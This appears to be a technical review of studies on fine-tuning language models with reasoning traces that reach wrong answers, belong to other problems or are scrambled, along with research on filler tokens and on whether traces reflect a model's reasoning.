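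## Fine-tuning on solutions that reach a wrong answer

Developers who filter reasoning traces by final answer discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer. They lose more when more of the discarded reasoning was correct.

A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of the studies below, gives an idea. Suppose that a trace has 20 steps, that each step is right 95% of the time regardless of the others, and that one wrong step is enough to spoil the answer. The share of traces with a wrong answer is then

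$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

On average, a trace has one wrong step (20 × 0.05). All of these wrong steps are in 64% of the traces, so a trace with a wrong answer has 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56 of them. The share of its steps that are right is

$$1 - \frac{1.56}{20} \approx 0.92$$

The filter would therefore discard almost two thirds of the traces, even though 92% of the steps in them are right.

This figure counts a step as right if it follows from the lines before it, even when one of them contains a mistake. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, only 39% of the steps in these traces are right. The higher figure matters if the student model learns how to get from one line to the next, while the 39% figure matters if it learns which results belong to which question.

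Errors within a real trace are unlikely to be independent. A teacher model that starts from a wrong interpretation of a problem may get nearly every step wrong, while on another problem it may make only one mistake. Wrong traces are therefore probably a mixture of nearly perfect ones and worthless ones, and the proportions have to be measured.

### Right and wrong traces from the same teacher

Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, with its long thinking mode switched off, solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in the right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. They fine-tuned one copy of each student model on the traces with right answers and another on those with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

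| Student | Before | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

They also repeated the experiment with a second loss function. Averaged over both, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and kept 94.7% of the accuracy gain. The second figure is fairer because it excludes what the students could already do before training. Llama lost the most, keeping 79% of its gain in the runs shown here.

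The results were similar with a teacher from another model family, with science questions as training data, and on tests of general knowledge and programming. The largest gap on mathematics in these checks was 2.1 points, when Qwen3-4B wrote the traces with its thinking mode on.

Training mainly made the students more reliable. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 6.9% of its answers right but solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on incorrect ones raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. The teacher's answers may not have to be correct if the student can already solve the problems occasionally.

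### Habits or facts

Yu and colleagues propose a "behavioral hypothesis" to explain their findings. They suggest that student models mainly learn to organize what they already know into sustained, step-by-step reasoning, and that the facts in the traces matter less.

One example is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect trace rewrites the factors as (*k* + 1)/*k* but starts from *k* = 2 instead of 1, so it arrives at 503/2. It still demonstrates the cancellation method as well as the correct trace does.

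To test whether students memorized the mistakes, Yu and colleagues gave them the training problems again. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of these problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces, and 34.6% after training only on traces that reached a wrong answer. The last result is less surprising if the teacher's wrong answers to a problem varied, as they probably often did, because the student then had no single wrong answer to memorize.

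In a second, more convincing test, Yu and colleagues selected problems that a student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts (444 for Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B). They trained each student on many traces for its own easy problems. Each student's scores on other benchmarks improved about as much as after training on 3,000 random problems, so it can't have been learning mainly new answers. Variety among the problems also mattered little. Sampling 500 problems 128 times each and keeping the correct traces worked as well as sampling 16,000 problems four times each.

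Incorrect traces also helped when added to correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces and 26.4% when the data also included 2,560 incorrect ones. But the second training set was six times as large, so this only shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding no traces. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

### A comparison with human solutions

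In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared model-written traces with solutions by people. They had Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times and, where it reached both right and wrong answers, chose one trace of each kind. They used MATH, GSM8K, Countdown and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The table gives each student's best accuracy during training, in percent. The first column shows the model before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in its prompt.

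| Task and student | Untrained | Human solutions | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
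| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong traces beat training on human solutions in every row of the table that has both. The table omits Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and GSM8K because the model was already good at them and gained little from any of the data.

Human solutions are a weak baseline here, since training on them barely raised scores on MATH and GSM8K above those from a prompt with four examples. The best score during training can also overstate how well an unstable run performed. Averaged over the whole run, Llama scored 15% on MATH with wrong traces and 17% with human solutions. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, however, wrong traces still outperformed human solutions over five repetitions, with averages of 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong traces and 22.3% for correct traces.

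On GSM8K, training on wrong traces worked slightly better than training on correct ones, but the two sets covered different problems. The teacher produced usable wrong traces for only 594 problems, presumably the harder ones, and Chandra and colleagues compared these traces with 594 randomly chosen correct ones. The wrong traces may have done better because their problems were more instructive. Yu and colleagues' two sets have the same weakness, because a teacher gets hard problems wrong more often than easy ones.

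### Closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations: wrong traces contain many valid steps, and a student model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong traces, so the wrong traces were closer to what it would have written.

To test the second explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. This raised the best accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B model did better with the paraphrases than with the teacher's own correct traces, which gave 34%. On MBPP, paraphrasing raised accuracy by 5 to 18 points.

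Style therefore matters, but similarity to the student model's own writing may not be the reason. Paraphrasing lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, only from 3.996 to 3.873. In a published example, the paraphrase also ends with the answer line that the prompt asks for, which the human solution lacks. But a missing answer line can't explain the gains on MBPP, where the solutions are programs.

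Gemma-2-2B did worse when trained on its own traces, which should be the closest of all, than on traces from the 27B model. It reached 19% on MATH with its own correct traces and 15% with its own wrong ones, in each case 4 points less than with the 27B model's traces. The teacher's strength seems to have mattered more than closeness here, although Llama did not consistently do better with the stronger teacher.

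### When the reasoning is wrong throughout

Chandra and colleagues also asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions with invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of the correct 3.

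They mixed such solutions with correct traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. The table gives its best accuracy on MATH.

| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

After training only on flawed solutions, the student scored 9 points below the 17% it reached with human solutions, and 4 points below its accuracy before training when prompted without examples. Its loss before training was almost the same on the completely flawed traces (0.59) as on the correct ones (0.57). Training on text that resembles the student's own can therefore still lower its accuracy, and the validity of the reasoning accounts for up to 15 points.

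Fine-tuning on the ordinary wrong traces gave 19%, about the same as the mixture with 25% flawed solutions. This fits the idea that most of the content in the wrong traces is usable.

Countdown is the clearest case where wrong answers mattered but did less extreme damage. Students scored 16 to 21% when trained on wrong traces and 34 to 38% when trained on correct ones. Over the untrained models given four examples, wrong traces produced only a quarter to a third of the improvement that correct traces did, even though Chandra and colleagues had selected wrong traces whose final equations obeyed the rules of the game.

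In one problem, the player must make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. The correct trace computes 86 − 50 = 36, 63 + 36 = 99 and 99 − 42 = 57. The wrong trace begins with 86 − 42 = 44, then includes the step 63 − 6 = 57 although there is no 6, and ends with an expression that equals 31.

A wrong trace for a school mathematics problem often shows a method that would work without the slip. In Countdown, the method is to keep searching until an equation hits the target, and a trace that submits 31 when the target is 57 shows a search that stops too early. This difference probably explains the large gap. It would also explain why wrong Countdown traces worked as well as correct ones in Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' experiment on reasoning habits, because later reinforcement learning could correct the habit of stopping too early.

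### What a wrong answer reveals about the steps

The final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the steps. In a counting problem from Chandra and colleagues, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are 9 possible selections. The table shows shortened versions of two of the teacher's traces.

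| Case | Correct count | Trace that answers 9 | Trace that answers 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mathematics courses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Algebra without geometry | 3 | 3, by counting the first case again | 6, by miscounting the pairs |
| Geometry without algebra | 3 | 3, by counting the first case again | 6, by miscounting the pairs |

The first trace misunderstands the problem and reaches the right answer by luck. A filter that checks final answers would keep it and discard the second trace, which breaks the problem down correctly but makes the same arithmetic mistake twice.

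Chandra and colleagues read 20 traces with right answers and 20 with wrong answers, half of each from Gemma-2-27B and half from a 14B Qwen model. They judged the reasoning wrong in 6 of the right-answer traces. They found only minor problems in 13 of the wrong-answer traces and judged the other 7 wrong throughout. The sample is small, but if it is typical, the two training sets in these comparisons differ much less than their labels suggest.

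A better experiment would hold the wrong answer fixed and vary the quality of the steps. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) come close in *Stepwise-Querying*, where they added wrong-answer traces to a set of correct ones and tested four student models on GSM8K. Traces with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while traces with few valid steps lowered it for every student. This supports the explanation that wrong-answer traces help because most of their steps are right, since extra teacher text with bad reasoning didn't help.

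### Performance in other subjects

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that wrong traces can be better than correct ones for subjects outside the training data. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics collection, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For each source, they trained student models on correct traces, on the same number of wrong traces, and on both together. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

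| Training traces | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics, correct | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, wrong | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Mathematics, both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics, both with GLOW | 55.2 | 67.3 | 55.9 |
| MMLU, correct | 50.4 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| MMLU, wrong | 54.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
| MMLU, both | 50.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
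| MMLU, both with GLOW | 55.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 |

GLOW (gain-based loss weighting) is their method for using both kinds of trace. It gives more weight to traces that the student is learning slowly. If a trace's loss fell by Δ since the previous pass over the data, its weight in the next update is

$$w = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}\right)$$

The constants α and β scale the weights. With β = 12, a trace whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5α, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23α. Early in training, 75 to 80% of the highest-weighted traces reached a wrong answer.

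Tian and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B on correct and wrong traces with GLOW's weighting improved its out-of-distribution performance by 5.51% over training on correct traces alone. After mathematics training, most of the gain came from adding the wrong traces, which raised general reasoning from 51.4% to 65.6% without the weighting. After MMLU training, most of the gain came from the weighting. The sets that combined correct and wrong traces were also twice as large as the sets of correct traces.

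Tian and colleagues attribute the results to regularization, meaning that wrong traces are varied enough to keep the student from overfitting to a few solution patterns. As evidence, they show that the loss falls more slowly on wrong traces. Students trained on wrong traces also had 36% higher entropy while reasoning, meaning their next-token predictions were less certain, and they wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often. The researchers take this as a sign of broader exploration.

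However, the accuracy figures during training don't look like overfitting. A student that overfits to correct mathematics traces should get worse at other subjects as training continues, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 30.3% after five passes over the correct traces to 32.7% after 20. With wrong traces, it was already 44.0% after five passes.

Correct traces do not always transfer worse than incorrect ones. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model for three passes, it scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro with correct mathematics traces and 48.7% with incorrect ones. The extra hesitation in incorrect traces could also come from the problems, since a teacher is likely to hesitate more on problems it gets wrong.

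The most serious problem is that many of the mathematics traces marked wrong may have been correct. Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the error in each one. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 errors (71%) to the evaluation system, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the grading program failed to recognize a correct answer. If these classifications are right, most of the traces in this training set are good but mislabeled.

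Only 23% of the wrong MMLU traces fell into this category, and their advantage over correct traces was much smaller. Averaged over all five students, training on wrong mathematics traces gave scores 12.0 points higher than training on correct ones on general reasoning, and 4.1 points higher on planning and medicine. For MMLU traces, the gains were only 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on planning and medicine, and students trained on the wrong traces scored lower on MMLU itself. The evidence that real errors improve transfer is therefore weak.

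The mislabeled traces must still have differed from the correct ones, given the large gap between the students. They may have differed in the form of their answers. A grading program easily recognizes a single number but often fails to recognize expressions or answers in several parts. Students trained only on traces it accepted may have learned to end with a number, which doesn't help on multiple-choice questions. Tian and colleagues found that these students wrote more digits, but didn't test this explanation.

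### Answer filters in data recipes

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested answer filtering as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. An earlier version of their dataset left out traces with wrong answers. For the new test, they generated 63,200 traces with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of those that remained. The table gives the results for mathematics traces, in percent.

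| Filter | Mathematics benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 traces | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Answers that a GPT model judged correct | 61.4 | 40.0 |

Filtering traces by checking their answers gave mathematics scores 3.4 points lower than choosing traces at random, with standard errors of about 1 point. For code and science, some filters did better than random selection, but none clearly beat using all the traces. Guha and colleagues therefore built their final dataset of 1.2 million examples without an answer filter. The 7B model they trained on it scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size.

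GPT's errors in filtering may have contributed to the poor result, and a comparison using verified reference answers could give a different one. A teacher as strong as R1 probably produces few traces that are wrong throughout, so these results provide little evidence about weaker teachers.

The choice of teacher mattered more than any of these filters. Replacing R1 with QwQ-32B raised the mathematics score from 64.8% to 71.6%, even though QwQ-32B is the weaker model on average. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better teacher, and this may also hold when its traces reach a wrong answer.

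Difficulty may explain why removing wrong answers doesn't help more. Guha and colleagues improved their results by 4 to 6% when they kept only questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length. Filtering out wrong answers works against this selection, because it removes the most traces from the questions that are hardest for the teacher model.

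## Traces that do not belong to the problem

A trace that ends in a wrong answer usually still works on the right problem. Valmeekam and colleagues removed that connection by giving each training problem the trace of a different problem while keeping the problem's own correct answer, as in the last row of the baker's table. Such data can't teach a model how to get from a problem to its trace, or from the trace to the answer. If the model still does better than one trained on answers alone, the traces must help in some other way.

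### Search traces for mazes

The task is to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The training traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and next explores the cell *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start, and *h* is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A* then closes that cell and adds its free neighbors to the open list. A very short search, from cell (1, 3) to cell (2, 5), could look like this:

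```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 3 c1 c2
close 1 4 c1 c2
create 1 5 c2 c1
close 1 5 c2 c1
create 2 5 c3 c0
close 2 5 c3 c0
```

Each line gives a cell's coordinates, then *g* and *h*. A program checks a trace by replaying it, and rejects it if a line enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The path the search finds to the goal must also match the model's answer.

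Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. They trained some models on mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops and therefore only one route between any two cells, and others on grids with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. They also tested the models on two more kinds of maze without loops (Kruskal and depth-first) and on open caves made by a random walk. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved by any legal path, even if it wasn't the shortest.

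| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. With random walls, they also did better in a second run with different starting weights, scoring 86.8% compared with 64.9% for the models trained on correct traces.

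Part of this advantage may come from how the models fail. Across the test mazes, 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct traces were too garbled for the checker to parse, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. With random walls, the figures were 31% and 4%. Models trained on correct traces also often ran out of space before giving a path. A model that has learned to ignore its trace only needs to finish the trace before it gives a path, whatever the trace contains.

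Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, in a smaller dataset of 50,000 mazes. Models trained on this mixture were less accurate than models trained on all correct or all swapped traces, and they conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. But with a mixture, the model also has more to learn, because it has to use the trace in some examples and do without it in others.

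The advantage of swapped traces disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written out in English.

| Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

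They call these results largely consistent with the others. However, the model trained on swapped traces did worse than the model trained without traces on four of the five kinds of maze, and the model trained on correct traces did best on every kind except caves. On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 98%, but the one trained without traces did slightly better, so this score is no evidence that irrelevant traces help.

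### Validity after reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the small models further with GRPO, rewarding only the final path. The table shows each model's results on the kind of maze it had trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Valid traces among solved, before (%) | Valid traces among solved, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
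| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rose for all four models. Of the two trained on correct traces, validity changed little for one and fell by almost half for the other. For a model that had been trained on data in which three quarters of the traces were swapped, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%, while the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. This reward preserves validity only if valid traces help the model reach the goal.

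### Swapped traces in school mathematics

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues repeated the test on iGSM. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. In one version of the swap, the borrowed trace came from a problem with the same number of operations. In a separate experiment, they kept each trace with its own problem but scrambled the tokens in the trace's opening sentences. The table gives answer accuracy in percent.

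| Training traces | op up to 15 | op 15 | op 20 | op 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Swapped, equal operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
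| First 75% scrambled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Training on swapped traces gave 81.7% accuracy, lower than the 87.6% from training with no traces. The average is high because most of these test problems are short. The swapped model correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten. On problems with 20 or more operations, it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would be right about 15% of the time because any product with a zero factor is zero.

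### Extra computation

Swapped traces could still help by giving the model more computation before it answers. At each extra token, the model can attend to the question and compute internal results to use at later tokens. Experiments with filler tokens test this by replacing the trace with meaningless text.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a task called 3SUM. The model is given a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy when it processed a row of dots before answering. Without the dots it failed, even with five times as many training steps.

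The dots help because the task splits into parallel parts. One layer can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, and the next can look for a third number that cancels the sum. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written traces with the same parallel structure. Traces whose later steps depended on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning, didn't teach it this.

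Filler tokens, such as dots, can't replace a long chain of dependent steps. When a model writes down a result, the result re-enters the network at the first layer, so the next calculation can use the network's full depth. A dot carries no result back to the first layer, so adding dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence. Formally, transformers with any polynomial number of filler tokens stay within TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, while a long enough written trace can take them beyond it.

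Pfau and colleagues note that the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Newer models do benefit from it, even without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

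There is also direct evidence that some models compute something at the filler positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, transplanting the internal state at those positions from one example to another made DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 give the first example's answer. But extra computation doesn't explain every gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found improvements of up to 13 points, depending on the filler text. In one multiplication test, the improvement remained even when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem there.

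### Why mazes and school mathematics differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in how many sequential steps they require. A new kind of maze changes the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of calculations. The accuracy figures for iGSM fit this explanation. Without a trace, the model correctly answered every problem with four operations, 58% of those with ten and 25% of those with fifteen, and swapped traces didn't extend this range.

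The part of the explanation about mazes is untested. Valmeekam and colleagues tried mazes that require longer searches, but only with a model trained on correct traces. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches of familiar length to 16.2% on the longest. Without a model trained on swapped traces for comparison, we can't tell whether the meaning of the trace starts to matter in longer searches.

Several other differences could matter, and neither group has tested most of them. For example, the answer to an iGSM problem is a single number, while the answer to a maze is a list of moves. The maze model therefore writes many moves after the trace ends, and can use each one to find the next.

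The maze traces are also far longer, often thousands of tokens. In two examples from Puduppully and colleagues, the swapped model wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth for a problem about sharks and a problem about newts. This is unsurprising because the training traces were unrelated to the questions and the model always wrote its most probable token. A text that short and nearly fixed leaves little room for extra computation. Matching the number of operations should have produced longer traces for harder problems, but it didn't help, which is evidence against length as the explanation. However, even those traces would be much shorter than most maze searches.

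The iGSM models also saw more data, about 51 million different problems compared with 500,000 mazes for the maze models. With fewer mazes, a trace from the wrong maze may still teach something useful, such as which coordinates are neighbors. A model trained on answers alone would have to learn this from the paths. Neither study includes filler of the same length as the maze traces, which would show how much of the gain comes from computation alone.

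### Scrambled openings

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not measurably lower accuracy. The 2-point lead over clean traces on problems with 23 operations is not meaningful, since two clean runs of the same recipe differed by about 10 points there. Scrambling 30% did lower accuracy, but the model still correctly answered 75% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model without traces.

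None of these models' traces passed the checker, but the scrambled block alone was enough to make them fail. The sentences after it were well formed. Scrambling also leaves the names and numbers in place, so the block can store intermediate results even though nobody can read it as a derivation.

One published trace opens with a jumble of words, letters and numbers, then continues in normal sentences that use B as 13 and K as 22. No readable sentence defines either letter, but both values are correct for the quantities the later steps need. In another example, the model took a 5 from the jumbled block where it needed 14. Every later calculation was right, but the error carried through to the answer, which was 19 instead of 10.

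*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports the idea that traces store results. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces had little effect on accuracy. Replacing each written number with a single special token that held its value also worked, and outperformed ordinary traces on five-digit multiplication.

Storage reaches its limits as more of the trace is scrambled. With every sentence scrambled, accuracy on problems within the training range was 21 points lower than with no trace. These models scored near zero on longer problems because they mostly kept writing and never reached an answer.

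### Invalid traces after clean training

Models trained only on valid traces can still write invalid ones. In Puduppully and colleagues' clean model, 0.5% of correct answers at op 15 came with an invalid trace, rising to 7.5% at op 20 and 31.6% at op 23. The table covers all 4,096 test problems at op 23.

| Trace | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid | 750 | 1,611 |

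In the same data, valid traces led to a right answer 94% of the time and invalid ones 32% of the time, so validity still helps predict whether the answer is right.

Many of the 750 invalid traces contain errors that happened not to matter. In 377 of them, a step uses the wrong input. In 234 of these, the wrong input gave the same value, and in another 119 the wrong value was later multiplied by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and zeros are frequent. Another 352 traces don't parse, which may only be because they write a capital U for a quantity defined as u. The 31.6% would probably be lower in ordinary arithmetic with a more forgiving checker.

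The model was also weaker than the one it was meant to reproduce. At op 23, it gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of problems, while Ye and colleagues reported about 77%. Training for twice as long raised the figure only to 41.3%.

The maze models show the same pattern, even though mazes involve no modular arithmetic that could help wrong steps cancel out. As searches grew longer than those in training, the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 88% to 52%.

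### Short solutions

The iGSM models of Ye and colleagues may write short solutions because their training traces never contained an unnecessary step, though Ye and colleagues took the short solutions as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that compute every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions at op 15 were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after standard training.

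Puduppully and colleagues also found that the usual test can't distinguish a model that selects the necessary steps from one that simply works toward the end of the longest chain of dependencies, because every standard problem asks for the quantity at that end. They therefore kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. At op 20, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant statements. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were part of the calculation for the original question.

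These results show that the habit exists, but the model still seems to select only the necessary steps most of the time. More than 90% of its correct solutions to the changed questions had no unnecessary steps. The others averaged about five unnecessary steps in standard problems and eight in the larger ones, which suggests that the model occasionally solves most of the old problem.

Computing everything also unexpectedly improved accuracy at op 23. The model trained on these longer traces scored 68.7% there, and 67.0% in a second run, above all three clean models, although it did worse at op 15 and op 20. Its training traces contained more steps, so a problem with 23 operations was probably closer to its training data.

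### Wrong reasoning before right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) applied the test to question answering. In one example, a passage lists a man's employers with dates, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace classifies the question as one about overlapping periods and cites the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace names another kind of question and cites an irrelevant job, but is still followed by the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning.

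| Dataset and student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

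Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably improve answers. Their data support this. Correct traces clearly beat no traces in only one case, MARCO QA with Qwen, where they also helped more than incorrect traces. In the other cases, correct traces had no clear benefit, so the results with incorrect traces can't show that a trace's content is unimportant.

They also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. The classification step was right in less than half of the smaller models' traces on CoTemp QA, so fewer than half of those traces could be fully correct. The scoring of the other step looks too lenient, because models trained to cite wrong facts on CoTemp QA still scored between 57% and 75% for citing the right ones.

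A separate experiment tested how well people can follow the traces. Four groups of 25 participants each rated one kind of trace on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored about 3.4 for qualities such as clarity and predictability, while the short correct traces scored about 4.8. Yet R1's traces produced the most accurate student models in all but one case, and the short correct traces produced the least accurate. The traces that work best for training are therefore not necessarily the ones people find easiest to follow.

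### Whether to read traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from results like these that nobody should read traces as a model's thoughts. In their view, a phrase such as "aha" in a trace may only imitate how people write, and a resemblance to reasoning may be accidental. They don't deny that a trace can have a readable meaning, only that it must have one. They suggest thinking of the trace *A* as an addition to the prompt *T* that makes a correct solution more likely:

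$$P[\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + A] > P[\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T]$$

This formula doesn't require *A* to make sense to a person, but *A* can, because a correct derivation is also an addition that makes the right answer more likely. The important question is which additions do this, and on which problems.

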